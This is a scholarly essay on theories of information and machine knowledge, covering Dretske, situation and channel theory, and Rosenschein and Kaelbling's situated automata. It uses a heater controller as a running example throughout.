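The tones carry about 1.74 bits on average, weighted by how often each one sounds, so the device discards nearly three quarters of the information the needle registers. This loss lets it treat 32 and 43 miles per hour as the same, which the needle can't do. Dretske held that every act of recognition involves a loss of this kind. A program that matches an image against a stored template of the letter A, in one typeface and at one size, has only relabelled its input. To recognise the letter in general, it has to ignore differences in size, slant and typeface.

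Dretske used the distinction to separate seeing from believing. If you glance at a playground, you may see all 27 children but believe only that there are a lot of them. Your visual experience contains the number in analog form, but you haven't extracted it. As evidence, he cited experiments that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. People saw an array of nine or more letters for a twentieth of a second and could name only three or four of them. But a marker that appeared 150 milliseconds after the array had gone could determine which ones they named, so information about the other letters must still have been available then.

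The experiments support the claim that people take in more information than they report. Dretske also made the stronger claim that people experience this extra information, but the experiments don't show that.

Dretske stated in a note that the speedometer device nevertheless sees nothing and knows nothing. He thought its main shortcoming was that it couldn't change. The needle registers whether the car is doing between 30 and 35 miles per hour, but the device can't learn to sound a tone for that range. A child who can't yet tell a daffodil from other flowers may have better eyesight than her teacher and receive more information about the daffodil, but she needs a new way to code that information.

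### The learning period

Dretske also used learning to explain error. He compared a structure in the brain to a patch of blue ink on a map. The ink means that there is water at that place, even if the mapmaker was careless and there isn't any, because mapmakers gave blue ink the job of carrying that information. Dretske argued that brain structures get such jobs when we learn, without anyone assigning them.

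In Dretske's account, a teacher shows a child birds and other things and corrects the child's answers until some structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. Dretske admitted that how this happens was "a miracle" as far as he was concerned. During this *learning period* the teacher makes sure the examples are clear enough to carry the required information. Afterwards the structure's meaning is fixed, and poorer signals can trigger it. If the child then sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same type of structure has occurred with the same meaning, so the child has a false belief. What a particular belief means therefore depends on the information that earlier states of its type carried while the child was learning, not on the information it carries itself.

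Learning also partly explains why beliefs can have more specific content than information does. Every sample of water that a child learns from carries the information that oxygen is present, but the child's concept means water, not oxygen. Dretske argued that this is because the concept depends on which features of the samples cause the child's response, and that we can find this out by testing the child on rust or air. Both contain oxygen, but a child who has learned what water is won't call them water.

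### What the heater controller carries

When r = 1 in the controller, the probability that the room is cold is 0.98, so on Dretske's definition the register does not carry the information that the room is cold. It does carry the information that the room is cold or the sensor is wrong, because the reading raises the probability of that disjunction from 0.51 to 1. The same disjunction is the belief in the hedged assignment, which McCarthy's criteria had trouble excluding.

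We get the simpler content only if we rule out faults in advance. Dretske argued that anyone who measures information does the same. An engineer who describes a voltmeter as a noiseless channel assumes that its spring has not weakened and that the resistance of its leads is steady. Dretske called these background conditions *channel conditions*. If we counted every logically possible disturbance, including interference by a malevolent god, no signal would carry information, just as no pocket would be empty if we counted the molecules in it.

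If the background condition is that the sensor makes no errors, r = 1 guarantees that the room is cold, so the register carries that information. On a night when the sensor fails, this condition doesn't hold, and r = 1 doesn't carry the information.

Whether we can rule the faults out seems to depend on where the 2% comes from. If a damp connection inverts the signal for about a week every year, we can treat a dry connection as a stable condition and say that the register carries information for the other 51 weeks. If every reading has its own 2% chance of being wrong, there is no stable condition to hold fixed, and an error is a real possibility each time, like the twin brother who might walk through the door. Only the first controller carries information about the cold, even though both have the same table of probabilities.

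The house where the room is cold only 2% of the time is an even harder case. Half of its r = 1 readings are false alarms, but if we exclude faults as a background condition, the probability of cold given r = 1 is again exactly 1.

Dretske granted that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic, and said that our ordinary concept of knowledge has the same feature. In *Information and Information Processing*, Chater (1989) argued that this concession went much further than Dretske realised. On his view, a state carries information only relative to a chosen idealisation of the system, and changing the idealisation can move the boundary between perception and cognition almost at will. If Chater is right, information in Dretske's sense depends more on the people describing it than Dretske wanted, and his position is closer to McCarthy's than it first appears.

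Even with faults excluded, the register doesn't hold a belief, partly because of a problem with its semantic content. If the sensor can't err, "the room is cold" and "the sensor is signalling cold" are true in exactly the same situations, so each is nested in the other. Dretske accepted that a state can't have one of two such contents without the other. Cohen shows that under Dretske's definition the state has neither, because semantic content must not be nested in any other information the state carries.

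The controller also never learned anything. Its builders decided what r = 1 would stand for, just as mapmakers decided what blue ink would, and the machine can't change what it responds to. Dretske would therefore deny that the thermostat has the beliefs McCarthy ascribed to it. His reason concerns the machine's own history and abilities, not how useful it is for us to describe it as having beliefs, so it partly supplies the difference between minds and thermostats that Searle had demanded.

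### Measurement error and the end of learning

Suppes objected most strongly that real signals almost never meet a standard of probability 1. In everyday speech, we use "information" for much less. If a lawyer on holiday was due to fly into New York yesterday and to be in Washington tomorrow, his office has information about where he is, though it can't say exactly.

Dretske treated the click of a Geiger counter as a clear case of a signal carrying the information that an atom had emitted an alpha particle. Suppes replied that no counter in a complicated experiment is 100% efficient, and that physicists expect some false alarms and some misses. Dretske had also written that an attendant who reads a boiler's gauge knows what the pressure is. Suppes thought the attendant could know at most what the gauge reads.

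Dretske replied by appealing to channel conditions, the stable conditions that are held fixed. This works well for faults such as broken springs, but less well for what Suppes called nonsystematic errors, the small scatter that remains after physicists have removed every fault they can identify. Physicists have studied this scatter mathematically since the 18th century. No stable condition explains it, so there is nothing to hold fixed.

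Dretske's theory requires a probability of 1, and on the usual bell-shaped model of error, a gauge reading does not give that probability to any finite range of pressures. A range of five standard errors on either side leaves out fewer than one reading in a million, but by Dretske's own argument from lotteries, even that chance of error is too high. To say that the gauge carries the information that the pressure lies within a certain range, he would have to treat the rare large error as an irrelevant possibility, and it is hard to see why he could do that for gauges but not for lottery tickets. Later theories of content avoid the problem by accepting probabilities below 1.

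The learning period has drawn even more criticism. Cohen reports that many philosophers doubt there is a principled line between learning a concept and using it. For example, an engineer might train a heater controller by correcting it until r = 1 only when the room is cold. If a fault sets r to 1 in a warm room after training has ended, Dretske can call this an error. But if the same fault occurs a day earlier, during training, it is one of the cases that fix what r = 1 means, even though nothing inside the machine need differ between the two days.

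Dretske's account suggests that the learning period ends when the learner has a structure selectively sensitive to the right information. But he can't define the period as the time before the structure acquires its meaning, since that meaning is what he is trying to explain. He also can't start from the care a teacher takes with the examples, because a teacher already has beliefs about which things are birds.

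The theory also doesn't explain how states that an animal did not learn could misrepresent anything. Dretske allowed for innate concepts in his book, but a learning period can't give them their content. Another objection concerns words learned from pictures. If a child learns the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures, all the examples carry information about pictures of aardvarks, so the theory implies that the word means such pictures, when the child plainly learned a word for the animal.

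If a fault had occurred during training, it would also have set the controller's register to 1, so it isn't obvious that the machine learned to register cold rather than cold-or-fault. Jerry Fodor developed this difficulty into the disjunction problem. By 1988 Dretske was using a state's function, and no longer a cut-off date for learning, to explain how the state can be wrong.

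## Situations, constraints and information channels, 1983 to 1997

Barwise and Perry agreed with Dretske that information exists in the world before anyone interprets it. In *Situations and Attitudes* (1983), they started from regularities between types of situation, which they called *constraints*, where Dretske had used probabilities. Smoke means fire, for example, because every smoky situation is connected to one with a fire in it. Their main interest was language, and they thought that words carry information in much the same way as smoke, except that the regularities behind words are conventions.

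### Situations and attunement

A *situation* is a limited part of the world, such as a kitchen during one morning. Unlike a possible world, it leaves most questions open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014) gives the example of Mary buying a piece of cheese at the market. This situation *supports* the item of information that Mary bought cheese. It does not support the item that Armstrong landed on the Moon, because Armstrong is no part of it, and for the same reason it does not support the item that he didn't. Situation theorists call these items *infons*. They write each one as a relation, the things it concerns, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the relation holds:

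⟨bought, Mary, cheese, 1⟩

Partial situations remove one difficulty with treating propositions as sets of possible worlds. "The room is cold" and "the room is cold, and Armstrong did or did not land on the Moon" are true in exactly the same worlds, so on that view they are the same proposition. But a situation containing only the room supports the first and not the second. Partial situations do not help with Hesperus and Phosphorus, because an infon contains the planet itself and not a name for it.

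A constraint T ⇒ T′ means that for every situation of type T there is a relevantly connected situation of type T′. For example, a constraint links a dot moving upward on a radar screen to a plane flying north. Situation theorists say that s being of type T indicates that s′ is of type T′ if T ⇒ T′ and s is relevantly connected to s′. If T ⇒ T′ and T′ ⇒ T″, then T ⇒ T″, so one can derive Dretske's xerox principle without calculating probabilities.

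Barwise and Perry called a creature *attuned* to a constraint if it takes the constraint into account when it acts, even if it can't state the constraint. An animal that runs from smoke is attuned to the link between smoke and fire. But most constraints hold only under certain conditions, and an attuned creature may not notice when the conditions change. If a radar breaks, the dot on the screen may move upward while the plane flies south, and an air traffic controller who doesn't know about the fault may give the pilot absurd instructions. The dot then carries no information about the plane's direction, rather than false information, and the mistake lies in how the controller uses it.

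The heater controller is attuned in a very limited way. It runs the heater when r = 1, which suits its purpose only if r = 1 goes with cold. It cannot detect a faulty sensor, so it will heat a warm room whenever the sensor fails.

### The X-ray and its connecting facts

A constraint concerns types of situation, but we usually want information about a particular person or thing. Perry and the philosopher David Israel explained in 1990 how we get from one to the other. Israel and Perry, in *What Is Information?*, took the example of an X-ray that shows that Jackie has a broken leg, and separated the fact that carries the information from its content, the constraint and the *connecting facts*. The same analysis applies to the heater controller, here with its sensor in a kitchen:

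| | X-ray | Heater controller |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying fact | The film has a certain pattern | r = 1 |
| Constraint | A film with this pattern comes from a broken leg | While the sensor works, r = 1 only if the sensor's room is cold |
| Connecting fact | The film is an X-ray of Jackie | The sensor is in the kitchen |
| Content | Jackie has a broken leg | The kitchen is cold |

The constraint is not specifically about Jackie. Without the connecting fact, the film carries only the information that the person it shows has a broken leg. In a sequel, *Information and Architecture* (1991), Israel and Perry called this information *reflexive*, because it depends on constraints but not on connecting facts. The information about Jackie is *incremental*, because it is what the film adds once we take the connecting fact as given. If a clerk puts the film in the wrong envelope, a doctor who trusts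 the label will read the film correctly but conclude that the wrong patient has a broken leg.

One fact can also carry different contents relative to different constraints. Relative to the way bones block X-rays, the pattern on the film carries the information that a leg is broken, and relative to the way X-rays darken film, it carries the information that somebody switched on the machine. In the controller, relative to the constraint on the sensor, r = 1 carries the information that the kitchen is cold. Relative to the wiring between register and heater, it carries the information that the heater is running. Dretske would have said that the signal carries all its information at once, and he needed a separate rule to select one piece as its content. On Israel and Perry's analysis, nobody can fully state what information r = 1 carries without specifying a constraint.

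Constraints often hold only because people keep to a routine. A mercury fever thermometer stays at its highest reading until someone shakes it down. In their sequel, Israel and Perry imagined a doctor's office where the staff always shake the thermometers down after use and store them in a cool place. A high reading there carries information about the patient who has just used the thermometer, whereas in a careless office it might be left over from the previous patient.

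### Tokens, types and channels

Situation theory relied heavily on constraints without saying exactly what they were. In *Information Flow* (1997), Barwise and the logician Jerry Seligman tried to make the notion less problematic with a mathematical theory of information in systems that have several parts. They also objected that Dretske's definition leaves out particular things. An "event" in probability theory, such as throwing a seven with two dice, is really a type that many throws can share. But a particular photograph carries information about a particular person, and the process that connected the two determines whom the photograph shows.

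They therefore describe each part of a system by a *classification*, which consists of a set of *tokens* (the particular things), a set of *types*, and a relation that determines which tokens are of which types. They write a ⊨ α when token a is of type α. The tokens might be light bulbs at particular moments, and the types might be LIT, UNLIT and LIVE.

A constraint, written Γ ⊢ Δ, now relates two sets of types. It holds in a classification if every token that has all the types in Γ also has at least one type in Δ. For example, LIT ⊢ LIVE holds because every lit bulb is live. The constraints that hold in a classification make up its *complete theory*.

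An *infomorphism* connects the classification A of a part to the classification C of a whole. It is a pair of functions that run in opposite directions. One, f^, takes each type of A to a type of C. The other, fˇ, takes each token of C to a token of A. For every token c of C and every type α of A, they must satisfy

fˇ(c) ⊨ α if and only if c ⊨ f^(α).

If C classifies torches and A classifies bulbs, fˇ takes each torch to its bulb, and f^ takes the type LIT to the type "has a lit bulb". The condition requires that a torch's bulb be lit exactly when the torch has a lit bulb. fˇ has to map wholes to parts because every torch in the model has a bulb, but a spare bulb belongs to no torch.

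An *information channel* is a set of infomorphisms that connect several parts to the same whole, which Barwise and Seligman call its *core*. A core token connects two things if both are parts of it, as a torch connects its bulb to its switch. As a first proposal, they say that a's being of type α carries the information that b is of type β if some core token connects a and b, and the core's complete theory contains the constraint

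f^(α) ⊢ g^(β),

where f and g are the infomorphisms for the two parts.

On this definition, information is always true. If a is of type α, the token that connects a and b is of type f^(α). By the constraint, that token is also of type g^(β), so b is of type β. The xerox principle also holds, because two channels that share a part can be combined into one.

The definition doesn't mention causes, so one event can carry information about another even if neither affects the other. If two divers start thirty-minute countdowns on their watches at the same moment, one watch reaching zero carries the information that the other has too. An effect also doesn't always carry the information that its cause occurred. If either a slider or a push button can turn on a torch, and someone presses the button, the light doesn't carry the information that they pressed it, because the slider would have produced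 the same light.

The first proposal is very strict, since a constraint belongs to the complete theory only if no core token violates it. It also requires more knowledge than anyone has. People know only roughly how a torch works, and they reason with rules that have exceptions, such as "if the switch is on, the bulb is lit". In classical logic, adding a premise never makes a valid inference invalid, so this rule would still imply that the bulb is lit even when the battery is dead, as long as the switch is on. Barwise and Seligman argue that the extra premise violates a background condition of the rule, so anyone who adds it has to reason with a different theory.

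They represent a theory with such conditions as a *local logic*. Bremer and Cohnitz (2002), in *Information Flow and Situation Semantics*, say that a local logic consists of a classification, a set of constraints that obeys some standard rules of inference, and a set of *normal* tokens, all of which satisfy the constraints. Other tokens may violate them. The logic is *sound* if every token is normal, and *complete* if it includes every constraint that all the normal tokens satisfy.

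### The heater controller as a channel

The heater controller needs a channel with two parts:

| Classification | Tokens | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Register | The register at each moment | ONE, ZERO |
| Room | The room at each moment | COLD, WARM |
| Core | The room, sensor and register together at each moment | REG-ONE, REG-ZERO, ROOM-COLD, ROOM-WARM |

One infomorphism takes ONE to REG-ONE and ZERO to REG-ZERO, and takes each core token to the register at that moment. The other does the same for the room. There are four kinds of core token, so one example of each is enough:

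| Core token | Types | Share of moments | Normal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | REG-ONE, ROOM-COLD | 49% | Yes |
| c₂ | REG-ZERO, ROOM-WARM | 49% | Yes |
| c₃ | REG-ONE, ROOM-WARM | 1% | No |
| c₄ | REG-ZERO, ROOM-COLD | 1% | No |

The complete theory of the core does not contain the constraint REG-ONE ⊢ ROOM-COLD, because c₃ is a counterexample. So on the first proposal, the register does not carry the information that the room is cold, even at c₁, when the room is cold and the sensor has worked correctly. Dretske's definition gives the same result unless we treat the absence of faults as a background condition.

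A local logic can have as its constraints REG-ONE ⊢ ROOM-COLD, REG-ZERO ⊢ ROOM-WARM and whatever follows from them, and as its normal tokens those like c₁ and c₂. Relative to this logic, the register at c₁ does carry the information that the room is cold. The faulty token c₃ violates a constraint, but it is an exception and not a counterexample, because only normal tokens have to satisfy the constraints.

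Barwise and Seligman compare such cases to an experiment with gas in a sealed bottle. Boyle's law relates pressure, volume and temperature, so a thermometer in the bottle also carries information about the pressure. If the bottle cracks and gas escapes, the thermometer stops carrying that information, but nobody thinks this refutes Boyle's law, because the experiment no longer meets the conditions under which the law applies. The possibility of a crack also doesn't prevent the thermometer from carrying the information while the bottle is intact.

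The theory also covers cases where the constraint fails although nothing is broken. If we pair the register in one house with a room in another, r may be 1 while that room is warm. No core token connects the two, so this pair is not normal either. Bremer and Cohnitz make the same point about torches, where the rule linking switches to bulbs holds only for a switch and a bulb in the same torch.

### Which logic, and for whom?

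Dretske played down how much depends on the choice of what to hold fixed. Barwise and Seligman make this choice part of the local logic. Once we have chosen a logic, what information the register carries at a given moment is an objective matter, and the register can carry information without anyone knowing that conditions are normal.

But the definition allows far too many local logics. For example, the constraints REG-ONE ⊢ ROOM-WARM and REG-ZERO ⊢ ROOM-COLD, with c₃ and c₄ as the normal tokens, meet all its conditions. Relative to this logic, the register carries the information that the room is warm at c₃. This is the same reversed assignment as before, applied to information instead of beliefs. Even a register that flips at random would have a local logic in which the normal moments are those when it happens to be right.

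Barwise and Seligman would reject these logics because, like Dretske, they hold that information requires a regularity and not a run of coincidences. But the definition of a local logic does not express this requirement, and neither does the complete theory of a classification, which contains whatever is true of all the tokens. If a model of dice includes only the throws people have actually made, and none came up double six, then the model has the constraint that no throw comes up double six.

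The criterion for a normal token therefore has to come from outside the mathematics. If the damp connection causes the errors, an engineer can define normal moments as those when the connection is dry. If the errors are random, calling c₃ abnormal may only repeat that it is an error.

Later work has brought probabilities back into channel theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seligman published a version in 2014 in which a constraint can hold despite counterexamples if their total probability is zero. This might help with rare mathematical cases, but not with the heater controller, where the counterexamples to REG-ONE ⊢ ROOM-COLD have a probability of 0.01.

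The theory also leaves open whose logic should count. The encyclopedia gives the example of an air traffic controller who has only ever used one brand of monitor. Some of the controller's rules may fail for other brands, which would make the logic unsound, and some rules that hold for every monitor may be missing, which would make it incomplete. Barwise and Seligman considered defining information by what a person could legitimately infer from a signal. This would explain why someone who doesn't know Morse code learns nothing from a torch flashing SOS. But they saw that the definition depended heavily on the word "legitimately", because someone who infers that giant fireflies are causing the flashes gets no information from them.

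### Inference in place of truth

Collinson, Eckhardt and Pym (2026) take up the idea of defining information by inference in their reconstruction of situation theory, *Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-Theoretic Semantics*. They start from *inferentialism*, the view that an expression's meaning depends on how people use it in inference, and replace Dretske's requirement that information be true with a requirement that it be derivable from rules.

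Collinson and colleagues begin with rules that connect simple statements without words such as "and" or "not". For example, from "Amber is a vixen" we can infer "Amber is a fox" and "Amber is female". A set of such rules is a *base*. They replace infons with *inferons*, which look similar but get their meaning from two bases. The global base describes the context, and the local base describes what the inferon itself allows us to infer.

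In one account of situation theory, a constraint is meant to capture a possible rule of inference, and to be attuned to the constraint is to accept the rule. For someone to receive a statement as information, it must be derivable from the rules that come with the message together with the rules the receiver already has. A householder who has the rule "from r = 1, infer that the room is cold" can learn that the room is cold when the register r reads 1. A visitor without this rule can't, unless the message supplies it.

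This makes the receiver part of the theory, but it doesn't determine which rules the receiver should have. A visitor might have the reversed rule and infer from r = 1 that the room is warm. When the sensor has failed and the room is warm, even the householder, with the better rule, will infer that the room is cold. Collinson and colleagues conjecture that some version of the truth requirement survives, because they count only valid inferences as providing information, but they leave the details to later work. Without those details, the theory doesn't explain why the householder's conclusion is information when the sensor works but not when it fails, since the derivation is the same in both cases.

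## Situated automata, 1985 to 1995

Stanley Rosenschein came to machine knowledge from robotics, where a program that has to prove something before it acts may act too late. McCarthy and Hayes had wanted machines to store facts as sentences and derive further facts from them. In this tradition, a machine knows that a door is open only if it stores a sentence with that meaning or can derive one from other stored sentences. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, argued that this idea of knowledge was very limited. He proposed that a machine can also know the door is open because its state varies in the right way with the state of the door. He called his approach *situated automata*, after the term for machines that change state by fixed rules. Theorists still use logic to describe such a machine, but the machine need not contain any sentences.

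Rosenschein's relation between a machine's state and a fact is close to Dretske's and to Barwise and Perry's, since the state has to guarantee the fact. But Dretske wanted to explain how people and animals know things, while Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling wanted to build fast machines and prove what information their states carried.

### Histories and values

Rosenschein gave the mathematics most fully in a 1989 paper, which Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990) reprinted in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*. A system consists of *locations*, which are parts that can take different values, such as a register, a wire or the air in a room. A *history* w gives every location a value at every time, so w(a, t) is the value of location a at time t. The set W contains the permitted histories, which are those consistent with the laws of nature and the machine's wiring. A proposition is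 a set of pairs (w, t), the moments in permitted histories at which it is true.

The *meaning function* M for a location a takes each value v to a proposition:

Mₐ(v) = {(w, t) : w is in W and w(a, t) = v}.

A location carries the information that p if p is true at every moment when the location has its present value. In *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990) write this as K(x, p), where x is the location.

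The definition alone establishes very little, because the set for r = 1 is just the set of moments when r = 1. The strongest information the register carries is that it reads 1. It carries information about the room only if W excludes histories in which r = 1 while the room is warm. W therefore has the same role as laws and channel conditions in Dretske's theory and constraints in Barwise and Perry's.

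*The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) treats each logic gate in a circuit as an agent and works out how information flows from one gate to the next. A designer can therefore ask what information is carried by a location as small as a single wire.

### Why the logic is S5

K(x, p) means that p is true at every moment when x has the same value as it has at present. The principles of *S5*, the standard logic of idealised knowledge, follow from this definition without any assumption about minds.

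| Principle | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| If K(x, p), then p | The present moment is alike to itself, so p is true now |
| If K(x, p) and K(x, if p then q), then K(x, q) | At each alike moment p and "if p then q" are both true, so q is too |
| If K(x, p), then K(x, K(x, p)) | All alike moments have the same moments alike to them, so K(x, p) is true at all of them or at none |
| If not K(x, p), then K(x, not K(x, p)) | The same reason |
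| If p is true at every permitted moment, then K(x, p) | The alike moments are all permitted moments |

The top row means that K, like Dretske's information, can't be false. What a value carries depends only on the value and on W, so it is the same whenever the value is the same. The rows about what x carries about itself, which sound like introspection, therefore hold without the register examining anything.

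The bottom row includes information that Dretske ruled out, since he held that no signal carries what was already certain. By the definition of K, even a broken wire stuck at 0 carries the information that 7 plus 5 is 12, along with every law that holds throughout W.

Seel (1991) argues in *The Logical Omniscience of Reactive Systems* that logical omniscience, a problem for theories of human belief, is harmless in machines that respond quickly to their surroundings without storing any description of them. An observer who can't see inside such a machine lists the histories that fit what has happened so far, and says the machine knows whatever is true in all of them. The observer may have to draw long chains of conclusions in the logic, but the machine doesn't draw any, because it satisfies the logic without using it. Seel admits that this argument doesn't extend to people, who do fail to answer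 questions whose answers follow from what they know.

This removes the absurdity, but also much of the reason for ascribing knowledge. McCarthy's ascriptions helped to predict what a machine would do, and ascriptions of K often don't. Suppose a register holds the number 3,233, and in every permitted history such numbers come from multiplying two primes. The register carries the information that the primes were 53 and 61, since no others give that product. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, the register would still carry the information that identifies them, but a circuit that needed the primes to act would have to factor the number first. Rosenschein treated such computation as translation from one representation of information to another. He pointed out that a circuit only two gates deep can do any such translation in a finite machine, though it may need exponentially many gates.

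The S5 principles depend on exactly which histories W contains. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) showed in *What Can Machines Know?* that small changes in the assumptions about a system can subtly alter what its parts know.

### Keeping a stored value true

So far the theory analyses an existing machine. Rosenschein also wanted to start from what a designer would like a location to mean and derive a circuit that gives it that meaning.

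The method relies on a property that Rosenschein called *spatial monotonicity*. If we treat two locations a and b as one larger location, then

M₍ₐ,ᵦ₎(u, v) = Mₐ(u) ∩ Mᵦ(v),

where ∩ picks out the moments that belong to both sets. If a carries p and b carries q, the pair carries both, and no value of b can cancel what a carries. Engineers can therefore build the parts of a robot separately and put them together without checking every combination.

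A machine can't usually keep all the information it receives. *Acting to Gain Information* (Rosenschein, Burns and colleagues, 1993) describes a perfect tracker, which records exactly which states of its environment remain possible. An environment with 20 independent yes-or-no features has about a million states, so the tracker could need about a million bits, one for each state, to record whether that state is still possible.

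Rosenschein described what a machine stores using an *informational data type*, which consists of a set of values and two functions, M and R. M gives the meaning the designer intends for each value, and R maps each proposition to the value the machine should store when that proposition is true. Every proposition p must imply M(R(p)), so storing a proposition may lose information but can't add any.

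The designer also needs a function S that describes how the world changes. For any proposition p, S(p) is the strongest proposition sure to be true one step after p is. If u is the new input and v is the value now in memory, the machine's next value should be

f(u, v) = R(S(M(u) ∩ M(v))).

The steps in the formula, from the inside out, are to combine what the input means with what the memory means, work out what must be true a moment later, and store as much of that as the data type can hold. The machine's initial value is R(p₀), where p₀ is a proposition true of every permitted history at time 0.

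The proof that the stored value always has a true meaning is by induction. At time 0, p₀ is true and R adds nothing, so the meaning of the starting value is true. Suppose that at time t the memory v and the input u both have true meanings. Then M(u) ∩ M(v) is true at t, and by the definition of S, S(M(u) ∩ M(v)) is true at t + 1. Since R adds nothing, the meaning of the new value is also true at t + 1.

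Rosenschein's example is a memory location that stores Fred's age. The value [1, 14] means that Fred is at least 14. The 1 is a *valid bit*, which marks the number as usable. If that bit is 0, as in [0, 14], the value means nothing. If the memory holds [1, 14] and an input arrives that means "at least 16", the machine keeps the larger number and stores [1, 16]. A later input of "at least 12" changes nothing. If an input means that Fred is exactly 16, the machine still stores [1, 16] and loses the information that he is no older than that. Given that 18-year-olds can vote, a designer can add a bit that turns on when the number reaches 18. While that bit is off, the machine has no information about whether Fred can vote, which is different from having information that he can't.

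The induction assumes that every input is true. If a single faulty input puts 14-year-old Fred's age at 40 or more, the machine will keep taking the larger number and will be wrong for the next 26 years.

### Goals as a kind of information

McCarthy and Dennett ascribed goals to machines along with beliefs. Kaelbling and Rosenschein tried to define goals by means of K, so that they would need no separate theory. They assumed one fixed top-level goal, N, for "Nirvana", and defined

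G(x, p) = K(x, p implies N).

A location x has the goal p if it carries the information that p would be enough for N. So if x has the goal q and carries the information that p implies q, then x also has the goal p. This is how planners break a task into subgoals.

Under this definition, losing information and committing to a plan are two descriptions of the same event. Suppose one part of a robot carries the information that there is a sandwich in the right drawer and an apple in the left. It sends another part a signal that it would also have sent if the left drawer had been empty. The receiving part has lost the information that opening the left drawer is a way to find food. Kaelbling and Rosenschein say that we could equally describe it as having committed itself to opening the right drawer.

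They admit that a contradiction is always a goal, because it implies everything, including N. They dismiss this as trivial, but the same problem affects ordinary propositions. If x carries the information that p is false, then "p implies N" is true at every alike moment, because p is false at all of them. Everything a machine knows to be false is therefore one of its goals. Suppose the heater controller's sensor makes no errors. When r = 1, the register carries the information that the room is cold, so it has the goal that the room is warm, which looks right. But when r = 0, it has the goal that the room is cold. Both results hold whatever N is. The definition does better with goals about the future, such as that the room will be warm in an hour, because the machine doesn't yet know that they are false.

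### Rex, Ruler and Gapps

Rosenschein and Kaelbling built three programming languages on these ideas. A program in *Rex* describes a digital circuit whose parts all update together at each step. *Ruler* and *Gapps* run on top of Rex and let a designer describe the world and the task, from which a compiler produces the circuit.

Ruler handles perception. Wooldridge's survey page *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* (1994) quotes Kaelbling's example about rain. The designer states that whenever input bit 1 is on, it is raining, that whenever it rains the ground is wet, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out, then asks for an output bit that means the ground is wet. If a second input bit is off only when there is no sun, one bit of memory is enough. The finished circuit, which contains no sentence about rain, turns the memory bit on at each step if the second input is off and either the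 first input is on or the memory bit was already on.

Gapps, which handles action, takes a top-level goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones, and compiles them into a list of conditions with an action for each. In one of Kaelbling and Rosenschein's illustrations, a robot must avoid crashing, get a block into another room and avoid bothering people, in that order of importance. It pushes the block until the block is stuck in a corner, where pushing would mean hitting a wall. No action now meets all three requirements, so the robot drops the least important and asks someone to move the block. Once the person has moved it, the robot goes back to pushing. The robot does not reason about its priorities as it acts, although it appears to. Gapps built them into the list in advance, and the robot takes the action for the first condition that is true.

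Kaelbling and Rosenschein report that they used Gapps in various robotic applications, and Kaelbling also demonstrated methods of learning by trial and error on a small mobile robot. Rosenschein tested Ruler only on several small object-tracking problems. He and Kaelbling also used the theory to analyse existing machine-vision programs. They say that they understood those programs better afterwards but did not find a way to compile new ones from descriptions of what the robot would see.

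Rosenschein's method still requires a proof that the ground is wet, but the designer's computer carries it out before the robot starts. Moving the reasoning there was the point of the method. In an expressive enough language, however, no procedure can always find the circuit, so Rosenschein restricted Ruler to a simple language modelled on Prolog, a programming language based on logic. He also noted that a designer can stop the compiler early and still get a correct circuit, although it may carry less information.

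Planning is harder to do in advance. A robot in an office can't have a prepared response for every arrangement of people and furniture, or for every request it may receive. Kaelbling and Rosenschein answered that their theory allows the robot to plan while it runs. A planner can work alongside the circuit for as many steps as it needs, and the robot reacts as best it can until the planner finishes. They counted the planner as part of perception because it detects that the world is in a state where a certain series of actions would reach the goal. For new requests, the designer can include a rule for each type of request or let the robot apply the Gapps rules while it runs, with a limit on how many it may apply at each step.

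These answers show that the theory can describe a machine that plans, but such a machine loses the main advantage of a compiled circuit, a guarantee that the right response will arrive in time. Kaelbling and Rosenschein acknowledged that if the world changes quickly enough, the planner may keep restarting and never produce a plan. In *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents*, Kaelbling (1993) held that symbolic representations are often inefficient and hard to keep correct but are sometimes the better choice. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1995), in *A Situated View of Representation and Control*, presented the theory as a way to describe what information an agent's states carry, whether or not the agent manipulates symbols. Wooldridge wrote in 1994 that researchers did not yet understand the limits of the approach well.

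### What the heater controller knows

Whether the heater controller knows that the room is cold depends on which histories the designer permits.

| Permitted histories | What the controller carries |
|---|---|
| Any reading may be wrong | When r = 1, that the room is cold or the sensor is wrong |
| No reading is ever wrong | When r = 1, that the room is cold |
| The sensor takes readings in pairs, and at most one of each pair is wrong | When both readings are 1, that the room is cold |

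The top two rows repeat the results from Dretske's theory and channel theory. In the bottom row, the controller has a second bit, so it can store both readings, and the room doesn't change between them. Neither bit alone guarantees that the room is cold, but the two together do, because a warm room would have required two errors. Spatial monotonicity allows this, since the moments that belong to both sets can all be cold even though each set includes some warm ones. If each reading is wrong 2% of the time, so is the one-bit register, which always gives an answer. The two-bit controller is never wrong, but in the 4% of pairs where the readings disagree, it carries no information about whether the room is cold.

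Suppose the designer excludes all errors from the model and one happens anyway. The register reads 1 in a warm room, but the room is cold at every permitted moment when r = 1, so the designer's calculation still yields K(r, the room is cold). The proof that K implies truth assumes that the present moment is permitted, which is false here. Barwise and Seligman kept faulty cases in their model and marked them as abnormal. Here the model omits the faulty case, so the theory doesn't cover it and can't even classify it as an error.

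Other parts of the machine also affect what information a state carries. Kaelbling and Rosenschein observe that the more a designer fixes about the rest of the system, including how it acts, the more information each signal contains. If a robot never drives backwards, a jolt may carry the information that something is in front of the robot. If the designer later lets the robot reverse, the same jolt carries less information, although the sensor is unchanged.

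This suggests that the meanings belong to the designer rather than the machine. Rosenschein wrote that the symbols or numbers in a machine matter partly because they are meaningful to its designer. Rosenschein and colleagues answered this kind of worry by contrasting their work with ordinary AI, in which designers attach meanings to symbols somewhat arbitrarily. In a situated automaton, the meaning a designer assigns to a state has to match a real correlation.

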